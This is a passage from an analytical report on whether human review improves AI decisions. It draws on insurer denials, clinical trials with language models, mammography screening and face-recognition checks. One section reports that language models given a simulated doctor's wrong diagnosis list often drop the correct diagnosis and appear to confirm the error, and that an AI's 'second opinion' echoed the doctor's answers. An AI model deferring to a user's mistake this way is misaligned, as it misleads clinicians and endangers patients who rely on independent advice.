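The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a wrongful denial of care can do much more harm than a wrongful approval. Suppose it does five times as much. An insurer's software approves 9,000 requests and denies 1,000, and 2 percent of the approvals and 10 percent of the denials are wrong. Reviewers again correct half of the errors and wrongly reverse 5 percent of the correct decisions. All these numbers are invented. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm done by one wrongful approval.

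| Cases reviewed | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | All errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 180 | 280 | 680 |
| Denials only | 50 | 225 | 275 | 475 |
| Everything | 491 | 135 | 626 | 2,590 |

Reviewing denials hardly changes the number of errors, but it cuts the harm by 30 percent because the reviewers' mistakes are wrongful approvals, which do less harm. Reviewing approvals increases the harm because it saves the insurer from 90 payments it did not owe but denies care to 441 patients who were entitled to it. Given the relative harm of the two kinds of error, the break-even error rate is about 2 percent for denials and 33 percent for approvals.

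This supports the state laws that require a reviewer only for denials. The result for approvals assumes that reviewers overturn correct approvals as readily as correct denials, which may be too pessimistic. Reviewing approvals would help if reviewers overturned fewer than about one correct approval in 500.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on its cost. In the example, 1,000 reviews of denials prevent 205 units of harm, so a review is worthwhile if it costs less than about a fifth of the harm of a wrongful approval. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) derive a similar break-even cost for cases that software passes to an expert in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*. They assume that the expert is always right, so they overstate the value of a reviewer who makes mistakes.

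### When the reviewer and the AI rely on the same evidence

The number of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on whether they have information the software lacks. If the software relies on a mistake in a patient's chart, a reviewer who reads only that chart will probably repeat the mistake.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI system that each draw on a common pool of evidence. It measures overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who combined all the evidence correctly could only gain from seeing the AI's output. The person in the model instead treats that output as independent evidence and so counts the shared part twice, an error called correlation neglect.

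Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 percent of sick people and 1 percent of healthy ones. After one flag, the chance that the patient is sick is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, it rises to 83 percent. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5 percent, though a doctor who overlooks the overlap will believe it is 83 percent.

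The model compares the person alone, the AI alone and the person assisted by the AI. Amin and colleagues call it impairment when the AI's output makes the person's decisions worse, complementarity when the two together beat either alone, and automation when the AI does best by itself. If the overlap is below one half, the AI's output always helps the person, but a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than the two together. With more overlap, a weak AI impairs the person's judgment, and complementarity begins only once the AI improves. If the overlap is very high, the person should decide alone until the AI's evidence is more precise than theirs, and the AI should decide alone after that.

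For a rule that requires review, the important comparison is between the AI alone and a person assisted by it. In the automation regime, requiring review makes decisions less accurate. That regime can begin soon after the AI becomes more accurate than the person. Amin and colleagues plot a case where the person's evidence is as precise as what was known beforehand. In that case, the regime begins when the AI's evidence is about 1.5 times as precise as the person's if the overlap is 45 percent, and only 1.1 times if it is 67 percent.

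These thresholds come from a model, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in hospitals or police departments. The model also assumes that people never learn to discount shared evidence, though Amin and colleagues expect training or better interfaces to help. A rule can reduce the overlap, for example by requiring an insurer's doctor to call the treating physician. Reviewers could also decide before they see the AI's output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining separate human and AI judgments improved accuracy.

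An organization can test its own review process by showing reviewers the AI's recommendation in only a random selection of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) explains how to use such an experiment to compare decisions made by people alone, by people with AI recommendations, and by AI alone.

### Selective review

Under selective review, the software decides the cases where its confidence score is high and passes uncertain or high-stakes ones to a person. Singh and colleagues trace the idea to Chow's rule, which sets out when a classifier should give no answer.

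Reviewing only the answers an AI is least confident about can be worthwhile even when its overall error rate is below the reviewer's break-even point. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a language model got 7.3 percent of 1,218 test prompts wrong. Only 25 of its 975 most confident answers were wrong (2.6 percent), so the other 243 contained about 64 errors (26 percent). The reviewer from the first illustration, who breaks even at 9.1 percent, would raise the overall error rate to 8.3 percent by checking every answer but lower it to 5.4 percent by checking only those 243. This assumes that the reviewer does as well on uncertain cases as on others, but cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people.

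Selective review misses wrong answers given with high confidence, because nobody checks them. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes software that sent 28 percent of its cases to review. Those cases included about 861 wrong outputs, but the software accepted about 564 other wrong outputs as reliable. Even if reviewers fixed 70 percent of the errors they received, a rate the paper assumes rather than measures, more than half of all errors would remain.

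Confident mistakes may be especially common in unusual cases. Singh and colleagues tested a method that lists the plausible answers for each case and sends the case to a person unless the list has exactly one answer. They calibrated the method so that the list would include the right answer in 90 percent of cases overall. When some conditions are very rare, the method can meet that target while leaving out the right answer in over 99 percent of the rare cases. Calibrating it separately for common and rare cases largely solved this problem in their tests. A law could also require review of every high-stakes decision, such as a denial of surgery, however confident the software is.

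Reviewers of uncertain cases also need useful information. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but didn't significantly improve it when the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer is needed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) got better results in fact-checking by showing people only the evidence the AI had found. This helped when the AI's judgment was right and did no harm when it was wrong, whereas showing the AI's verdict helped when it was right but did harm when it was wrong.

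Software can also flag the parts of a file that reviewers should check. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on applications for SNAP, the US food assistance program, before benefits go out. Choosing cases by a risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags for specific discrepancies. The AI tool is hypothetical, and the simulation assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and searching one part of a file takes ten. Chohlas-Wood found that the advantage held under many other assumptions. But the tool could not flag a job that the applicant never mentioned, because the file would contain no trace of it.

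### Staff time and attention

Suppose, for illustration, that a platform makes a million moderation decisions a day and reviewers spend 30 seconds on each. The reviews would take about 8,300 hours a day, which would require some 1,400 people working six hours each. With only 1,000 reviewers, the backlog would grow by 280,000 cases a day. Thirty seconds is also a short time for a review. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers needed just under five minutes to check a household's income. At five minutes per decision, the platform would need almost 14,000 reviewers. If it reviewed only the 1 percent of decisions that users contested, 140 people could give each case five minutes.

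Hiring enough reviewers does not ensure that they check decisions carefully. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer who accepts its every decision is also right 99 percent of the time. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if reviewers' pay depends only on how accurate their decisions are, the pay needed to keep them trying grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. If reviewers earn a fixed reward for each correct decision, the minimum reward needed grows tenfold when the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

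Yin and colleagues propose seeding the review queue with cases where the AI output is known to be wrong, and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting them. The employer controls how often these cases appear, so the incentive no longer depends on the AI's error rate. But reviewers in their model never change a correct output to a wrong one. Real reviewers might respond to the bonus by overriding more outputs, including correct ones, so the employer should also include cases that look wrong but are right.

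Even motivated reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this prevalence effect among people looking for rare blood cells. In the formula, c tends to fall along with e, so reviewers are least effective when the AI already makes few errors. Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected because both are likely to miss the same cases.

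### What a reversal rate can prove

Organizations often know how many decisions they reversed on appeal but not how many were wrong. Suppose that people appeal 1 percent of 100,000 decisions and win 30 percent of those appeals. That makes 300 reversals, or 0.3 percent of all decisions. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.3 percent, if all the unappealed decisions were right, to 99.3 percent, if they were all wrong.

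Even the lower figure assumes that the appeals were decided correctly. AcademyHealth (2026) points out that, for American insurers, a high reversal rate means that either the first decisions or the appeals are often wrong. A low rate could mean that the first decisions were good or that the appeal reviewers uphold almost every decision.

The 30 percent may not apply to all the decisions, because people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases than the rest, which would make the overall error rate lower. Others with equally strong cases may give up. In the AMA's *Over 80% of prior auth appeals succeed. Why aren’t there more?*, 62 percent of doctors said one reason they did not appeal a denial was that they expected to fail, and 48 percent said the patient's care could not wait. Estimates therefore depend on what is assumed about the other denials. In *Opening the Black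 Box of Prior Authorization*, Rigney calculates that one large insurer wrongly denied 0.74 percent of requests if only successful appeals count, and 7.6 percent if the other denials were wrong equally often.

Statisticians face a related problem, called selective labels, when they can observe outcomes only for the cases someone selected. A court can see whether a released defendant was arrested again, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if the judge also relied on facts missing from the data, the data generally give a range of possible results rather than a single figure without further assumptions.

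Checking a random sample avoids the problem with appeals if the checkers are reliable. If they examined 400 of the 100,000 decisions and found 40 wrong, the overall error rate would probably be between 7 and 13 percent. The US health department's inspector general used this approach in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Its reviewers examined a random sample of 250 denials from June 2019, including ones nobody had appealed, and estimated that 13 percent of denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

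## Controlled trials with doctors

Error rates estimated from appeal records are uncertain because nobody has established the right answer in most cases. Experiments avoid this problem by using cases whose answers the researchers already know. The researchers then compare how well people and the AI do separately and together.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, which is the arrangement most human-review rules are written for.

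The experiments measured performance on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. Based on the pooled results, people assisted by AI would score 6.4 points higher on such a test than people working alone (g = 0.64), but 2.3 points lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

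That small average loss combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination scored 4.6 points higher than people alone on the same imaginary test, but when the AI did better, the combination scored 5.4 points lower than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right only 55 percent of the time, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

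Adding a person to the AI therefore raised accuracy by 17 points on birds and lowered it by 4 points on hotel reviews. Review was much more likely to improve accuracy when the reviewers were better at the task than the software. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

Combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as they do when deciding whether to deny a claim, arrest a suspect or remove a post. Combinations did better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance.

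Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that many of these experiments used simple classifiers and came before today's language models. However, newer studies show much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, with only limited checks by the researchers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI divided the work, though this is only a correlation.

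Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The other 91 percent can show that AI helps people, but not that a person working with the AI does better than the AI alone.

The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. People working with AI tended to do better than either alone when the people got both explanations and feedback on whether their answers were right. With explanations but no feedback, the combinations tended to do worse. A radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy whether a scan showed cancer, but an insurer's reviewer may never find out that a denial was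 wrong unless the patient appeals.

Discussions of medical AI often confuse three questions. The first is whether AI helps doctors, which requires comparing doctors with and without it. The second is whether doctors improve on the AI, which also requires testing the AI alone. The third is whether doctors catch the AI's errors, which requires cases where the researchers know the AI is wrong. AI can help doctors a great deal even if they make its answers worse. For example, it might raise their scores from 70 to 80 percent when it would have scored 90 percent alone.

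### Does AI help doctors?

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Each case described a patient's history, examination and test results. Half the doctors could use the chatbot GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the others had only the references. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, its median score was 92 percent.

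One proposed explanation was that doctors didn't know how to question a chatbot. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list the disagreements and criticize each diagnosis. They used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, with 70 doctors, nearly all internal medicine specialists. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system, and could then revise them.

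This time AI clearly helped. Doctors scored 75 percent on average without it, 82 percent if they consulted it after answering, and 85 percent if they saw its analysis first. The difference between the last two scores could be chance, since the trial was too small to detect a gap under about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that most affect the patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which is unlikely to be chance.

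The 75 percent came from the first answers of the 43 doctors who consulted the AI afterward. They may have tried less hard than usual if they knew they could revise their answers. Also, only 8 percent of the doctors in this trial had never used a chatbot, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial. The new design may not explain the whole improvement.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's second opinions were not independent, even though they had told it to analyze the case for itself. When the AI had already seen the doctor's answers, its list of diagnoses included all of the doctor's in 48 percent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 percent when it worked first.

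Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how language models respond when a doctor is wrong. They gave the models 61 difficult published cases, along with a simulated doctor's list of diagnoses that left out the correct one. The list made 14 of the 21 model versions significantly less likely to include the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o included it 29.8 percentage points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. If a doctor shares a mistaken diagnosis before asking for an AI's view, the AI may therefore repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it independently.

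Other trials also suggest that AI often helps doctors, but not all of them, and not always in ways that matter to patients. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, describe a later trial by Goh's group on treatment decisions, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed the trials of doctors using language models and judged the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

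A trial in Kenya tested an AI tool in the care of real patients rather than on written cases. It involved more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Many people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician decides, so even an improvement in decisions can be hard to detect in patients' health.

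### Do doctors improve on the AI?

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87 percent on average, slightly above both groups of doctors who used it. The difference could be due to chance, partly because the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's answers. The trial therefore doesn't show that doctors using the AI did worse than the AI alone, but it gives no sign that they did better.

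A larger study used harder and more realistic questions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Expert doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much they would help or harm the patient. In 2026 the researchers ran a randomized study in which 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use only conventional references, for two they could use the language model GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any tool they liked.

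The doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Some never used it, and those who did sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. The AI often suggested appropriate steps that the doctors left out of their plans.

However, the doctors also thought of appropriate steps that the AI had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and the AI as they had used it. The doctors lost this benefit by discarding good advice.

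The scores may be too low for doctors and language models alike. Plans lost points for omissions, often even when they implied the missing step. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues think plans may leave these out because they do not seem to be part of the task.

Doctors fell much further behind in a study of rare diseases. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 23 doctors from 10 hospitals with a system that combines the reasoning of several language models. They used records of 1,287 past cases, of which 371 involved a rare disease. To succeed on a rare case, a doctor or the system had to recognize that the disease might be rare, diagnose it, choose a treatment and predict the outcome, all correctly. The system succeeded in 21.3 percent of the rare cases (about 79 patients), doctors using the system in 10.0 percent (37) and unaided doctors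 in 0.8 percent (3).

Much of the difference arose at the start. Unaided doctors suspected a rare disease in only 37 percent of the patients who had one, compared with 57 percent for assisted doctors and 78 percent for the system. The doctors had to commit to an answer before they saw the system's output. Seeing it led them to correct about half of their wrong answers at this stage and abandon only 7 percent of their right ones, so the AI was useful as a check on their decisions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have kept the other wrong answers because they distrusted the AI or had become attached to their first idea, but did not test either explanation.

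| Trial | What the researchers measured | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Median score on written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Average score on the same cases | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chen and colleagues | Rare-disease cases correct at every stage | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

These results support the accuracy objection to a firm requirement of review, but only indirectly. The doctors in these trials used AI to help write their own answers, while a reviewer at an insurer usually gets a finished recommendation and must decide whether to accept it. Accepting a recommendation takes less effort than rewriting it, so the reviewer might reject good advice less often than the doctors did, but might also let more errors through.

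### Do doctors catch the AI's errors?

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested this directly by giving radiologists wrong suggestions on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

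| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They also misrated almost 18 percent of the mammograms when the suggestion was right. By the break-even formula, such reviewers would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 28 percent of cases. For the inexperienced radiologists, the figure is just over 50 percent. These estimates are rough, since radiologists often disagree about BI-RADS ratings and the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong.

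Wrong suggestions can also affect where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI wrongly indicated that a scan was clear, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent, and they spent less time looking at the cancers. This suggests that some readers never examined the evidence that the AI was wrong. Asking them to use their own judgment would not help unless they looked at the image as carefully as they would without the AI.

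Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch bad AI recommendations. In their study, 457 clinicians at American hospitals diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Their accuracy was 73 percent without AI. Some then received predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose heart failure in patients with obesity. This lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, their accuracy still fell by about 9 points. Bokov and colleagues note that the explanations did not eliminate the harm, even though some pointed to parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

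Teaching doctors about AI doesn't reliably stop them from relying on its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training that included how to spot AI errors. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases and were free to reject them. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. The training did not prevent these doctors from relying on the wrong advice.

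Doctors can also trust AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had read. Amin and colleagues later built this mistake, called correlation neglect, into their model. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

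The clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did make the radiologists more accurate. A rule that requires review could therefore ensure that reviewers have the patient's records as well as the AI's output.

Individual results also differ widely from the average. Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* describes related research led by Feiyang Yu, in which AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. Years of practice and specialty did not reliably predict who would benefit. A law that requires reviewers to have a license and experience may therefore not select the people best at checking an AI system.

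Doctors catch some errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI stated that a patient had a fever. A doctor pointed out that the case mentioned no fever, and the AI replied that the patient's temperature, 99.6°F, was too low to count as one. That mistake was easy to check because the temperature was in the file. An omission is harder to notice because the AI's answer contains nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues found that applying language models' advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. To catch an omission, a reviewer has to work out what the patient needs as well as check what the AI has written.

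Wu and colleagues also had language models check each other's plans, and found that this could reduce harmful errors if a strong model did the final check. Using models from different companies worked better than having a model review its own work, probably because they made fewer of the same errors. But adding a weaker model sometimes made the plans worse, as a weaker human reviewer can.

### The Swedish mammography trial

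The trial with the clearest results for patients reduced human review without removing it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans with low and moderate scores, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked areas of concern on the more suspicious scans.

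The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan but before the next scheduled screening. Some of these are tumors that the radiologists missed, and others grew after the scan. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women (about 82 women), and the standard group had 1.76 per 1,000 (about 93). That difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers set out only to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and the result met that test.

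Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Radiologists in the AI group also did 44 percent fewer readings, a little over one per woman instead of about two.

A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial compared less human review with more and cannot show what would happen with none. The remaining radiologist may have caught many of the software's mistakes or hardly any. To find out, researchers would need a third group in which the software cleared the lowest-risk scans by itself. The trial also cannot separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of marking suspicious areas, because the software did both in the AI group.

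MASAI is still good evidence for concentrating reviewers' time on the riskiest cases. Its procedure would have been allowed under a law requiring one human reader for every scan but not under a law requiring two, which would have almost doubled the work with no clear benefit to patients. The result may depend on this software and on these radiologists, who worked in an organized screening program. A hospital with a less accurate system or less experienced readers could not assume that one reader would be enough.

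### The limits of test cases and older models

Most of the other trials used written cases, which put doctors at a disadvantage. Doctors often do better than software by obtaining information that it lacks, but in a written case someone has already questioned the patient, done the examination and selected the relevant facts. Everett and colleagues add that language models learn from large amounts of text, including similar cases, so the format may suit them better than a real consultation would.

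In other ways the trials probably overstate how well human reviewers perform. The doctors were volunteers who knew researchers were studying them. Those in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than 10 minutes on each case, far longer than an insurer or a busy clinic might allow. A one-hour session also can't show whether doctors get careless or lose some of their skill after months of mostly correct AI output.

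Wrong suggestions were unusually common in the experiments that tested wrong advice. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and in half of the cases for some of the doctors in Pakistan. Doctors would probably lose trust in a deployed system that was wrong so often, and they might then check it more carefully. But people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so doctors could do even worse with a system that seldom makes mistakes. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

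Newer models have overtaken the AI in most of these trials. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, and Everett and colleagues finished recruiting doctors in January 2025. Even GPT-5.4, which Wu and colleagues chose in April 2026 as the strongest model on their test, is no longer the latest. The scores for AI working alone are therefore probably too low for current systems. More accurate AI strengthens the accuracy objection. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro in the study by Lopez and colleagues suggests that some weaknesses may also disappear.

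The trials' findings about doctors themselves may hold for longer. Both in experiments before mid-2023 and in newer ones on generative AI, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This result held even though the technology had changed greatly. But almost all of this evidence on doctors concerns diagnosis and treatment. None of the trials reproduced the conditions under which a doctor reviews an insurer's denial. That doctor has to apply coverage rules as well as medical knowledge, works for a company that saves money when the denial stands, and can call the treating physician.

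## Experiments with face matching, risk scores and content moderation

A police employee who checks a face match has a narrower job than the doctors in those trials, because the software suggests a person and the employee only accepts or rejects the match. Experiments on this job are also easier to interpret, since researchers know whether two photographs show the same person. They are rarely that sure of the correct answer for risk scores or social media posts.

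### How a face search works

A face recognition algorithm has three parts, which the US National Academies call the detector, the feature extractor and the comparator. The detector finds the face in a photo. The extractor turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes it. The comparator gives two templates a similarity score.

Some face matching systems compare two photos, such as a picture of a traveler and the photo in her passport. A police search usually compares one image with every face in a database and returns the highest-scoring ones as a list of candidates, even if the person in the image is not in the database. Many systems also set a threshold and treat only scores above it as matches. A strict threshold reduces false matches, but a search of a large database can still produce several. If 1 in 100,000 strangers would score above the threshold, a search of a million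 unrelated faces would return about 10 false matches.

The software picked those 10 people out of a million because they resemble the person in the probe image, and the reviewer has to tell them apart from that person. The bigger the database, the more likely it is to contain someone who looks almost identical.

People find face matching hard even without software. In a study by White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, officers wrongly accepted 14 percent of "fraudulent" photos when they compared ID cards with the people carrying them. On tests with photographs, the officers did no better than students.

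### Checking a candidate list

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists that commercial software had drawn from more than a million Australian passport photos. Each list showed a passport applicant and eight candidates. The candidates included an older photo of the applicant in half the lists and were all strangers in the other half. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

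Passport officers who checked such lists in their daily work got 48 percent right, and so did untrained participants. Anyone who answered "no match" every time would have got 50 percent. Specialist examiners, who spend much of their working day comparing faces, got 69 percent, though only seven took part. Students in an earlier round had no time limit and still got only 45 percent of the lists for adults right, so time pressure does not explain the poor results.

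The examiners did better than the other groups because they picked the wrong person less often, though they overlooked the applicant about as often. Picking the wrong person matters more to the police because it can put an innocent person under suspicion, while overlooking a culprit loses a lead.

Length of service made no difference to the passport staff's accuracy, and individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff by testing their ability. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* supports this. Seven "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, scored 76 percent on the same kind of list, about as well as the forensic examiners.

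Newer software has not made the reviewer's job easier. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces chosen with the help of four current commercial algorithms. Most pairs showed two different people whom an algorithm would have wrongly matched at one of several threshold settings. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's decision. They accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches from the least strict range of settings as the same person, but 21 percent of those from the strictest, because only the closest lookalikes meet a strict threshold.

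A strict threshold still leaves fewer false matches after review, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the software's errors. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of strangers. If it wrongly matches 1 pair in 1,000, reviewers who miss 8.5 percent of the errors let about 85 through. If it wrongly matches 1 in 100,000, reviewers who miss 21 percent let through about two.

The volunteers also failed to recognize a third of the true matches. By the break-even formula, reviewers like these would reduce errors at the strictest settings only if more than about 29 percent of the software's matches were false. The share is far higher on a police candidate list, where nearly all the faces belong to people other than the culprit. At an airport gate, where almost every traveler is genuine, the same reviewers would add errors. The 29 percent figure is probably too high, because the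 true matches in the experiment were unusually difficult and nine of the 12 pairs each volunteer saw showed strangers, which may have made the volunteers suspicious.

At the strictest settings, volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others of similar accuracy. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that before buying an algorithm, agencies test how well reviewers catch its errors.

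### Seeing the verdict first

Police reviewers normally know that the software has proposed a match. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured the effect of that knowledge with 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group of volunteers saw only the photos, while the others also saw a label saying that a computer, or another person, had judged the pair to be the "same person" or "different people". Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no useful information.

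| Label on the pair | Strangers judged to be the same person | True matches recognized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because a label that increased mistakes on one kind of pair reduced them on the other. The volunteers could tell faces apart about as well as before, but the labels changed how much resemblance they needed before calling a pair a match.

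The labels had the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. This is a problem for procedures in which several employees review a match one after another, because knowing that the first investigator confirmed the match may influence the second much as the software's verdict would. The effect may be stronger when the face is hard to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked.

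Real software is right far more often than those labels were, so following it usually helps. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two to 10 seconds, gave an answer, then saw a simulated system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65 to 79 percent, well below the system's.

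When the system was wrong, its verdict made people less accurate. They dropped a correct answer in favor of the system's wrong one in 138 of 774 such cases. But most of the gap in accuracy between people and the system came from people rejecting its correct verdicts. The published totals imply that they rejected at least 14 percent of these. The photos had disappeared by the time the verdict came up, whereas a police reviewer can normally look at them again.

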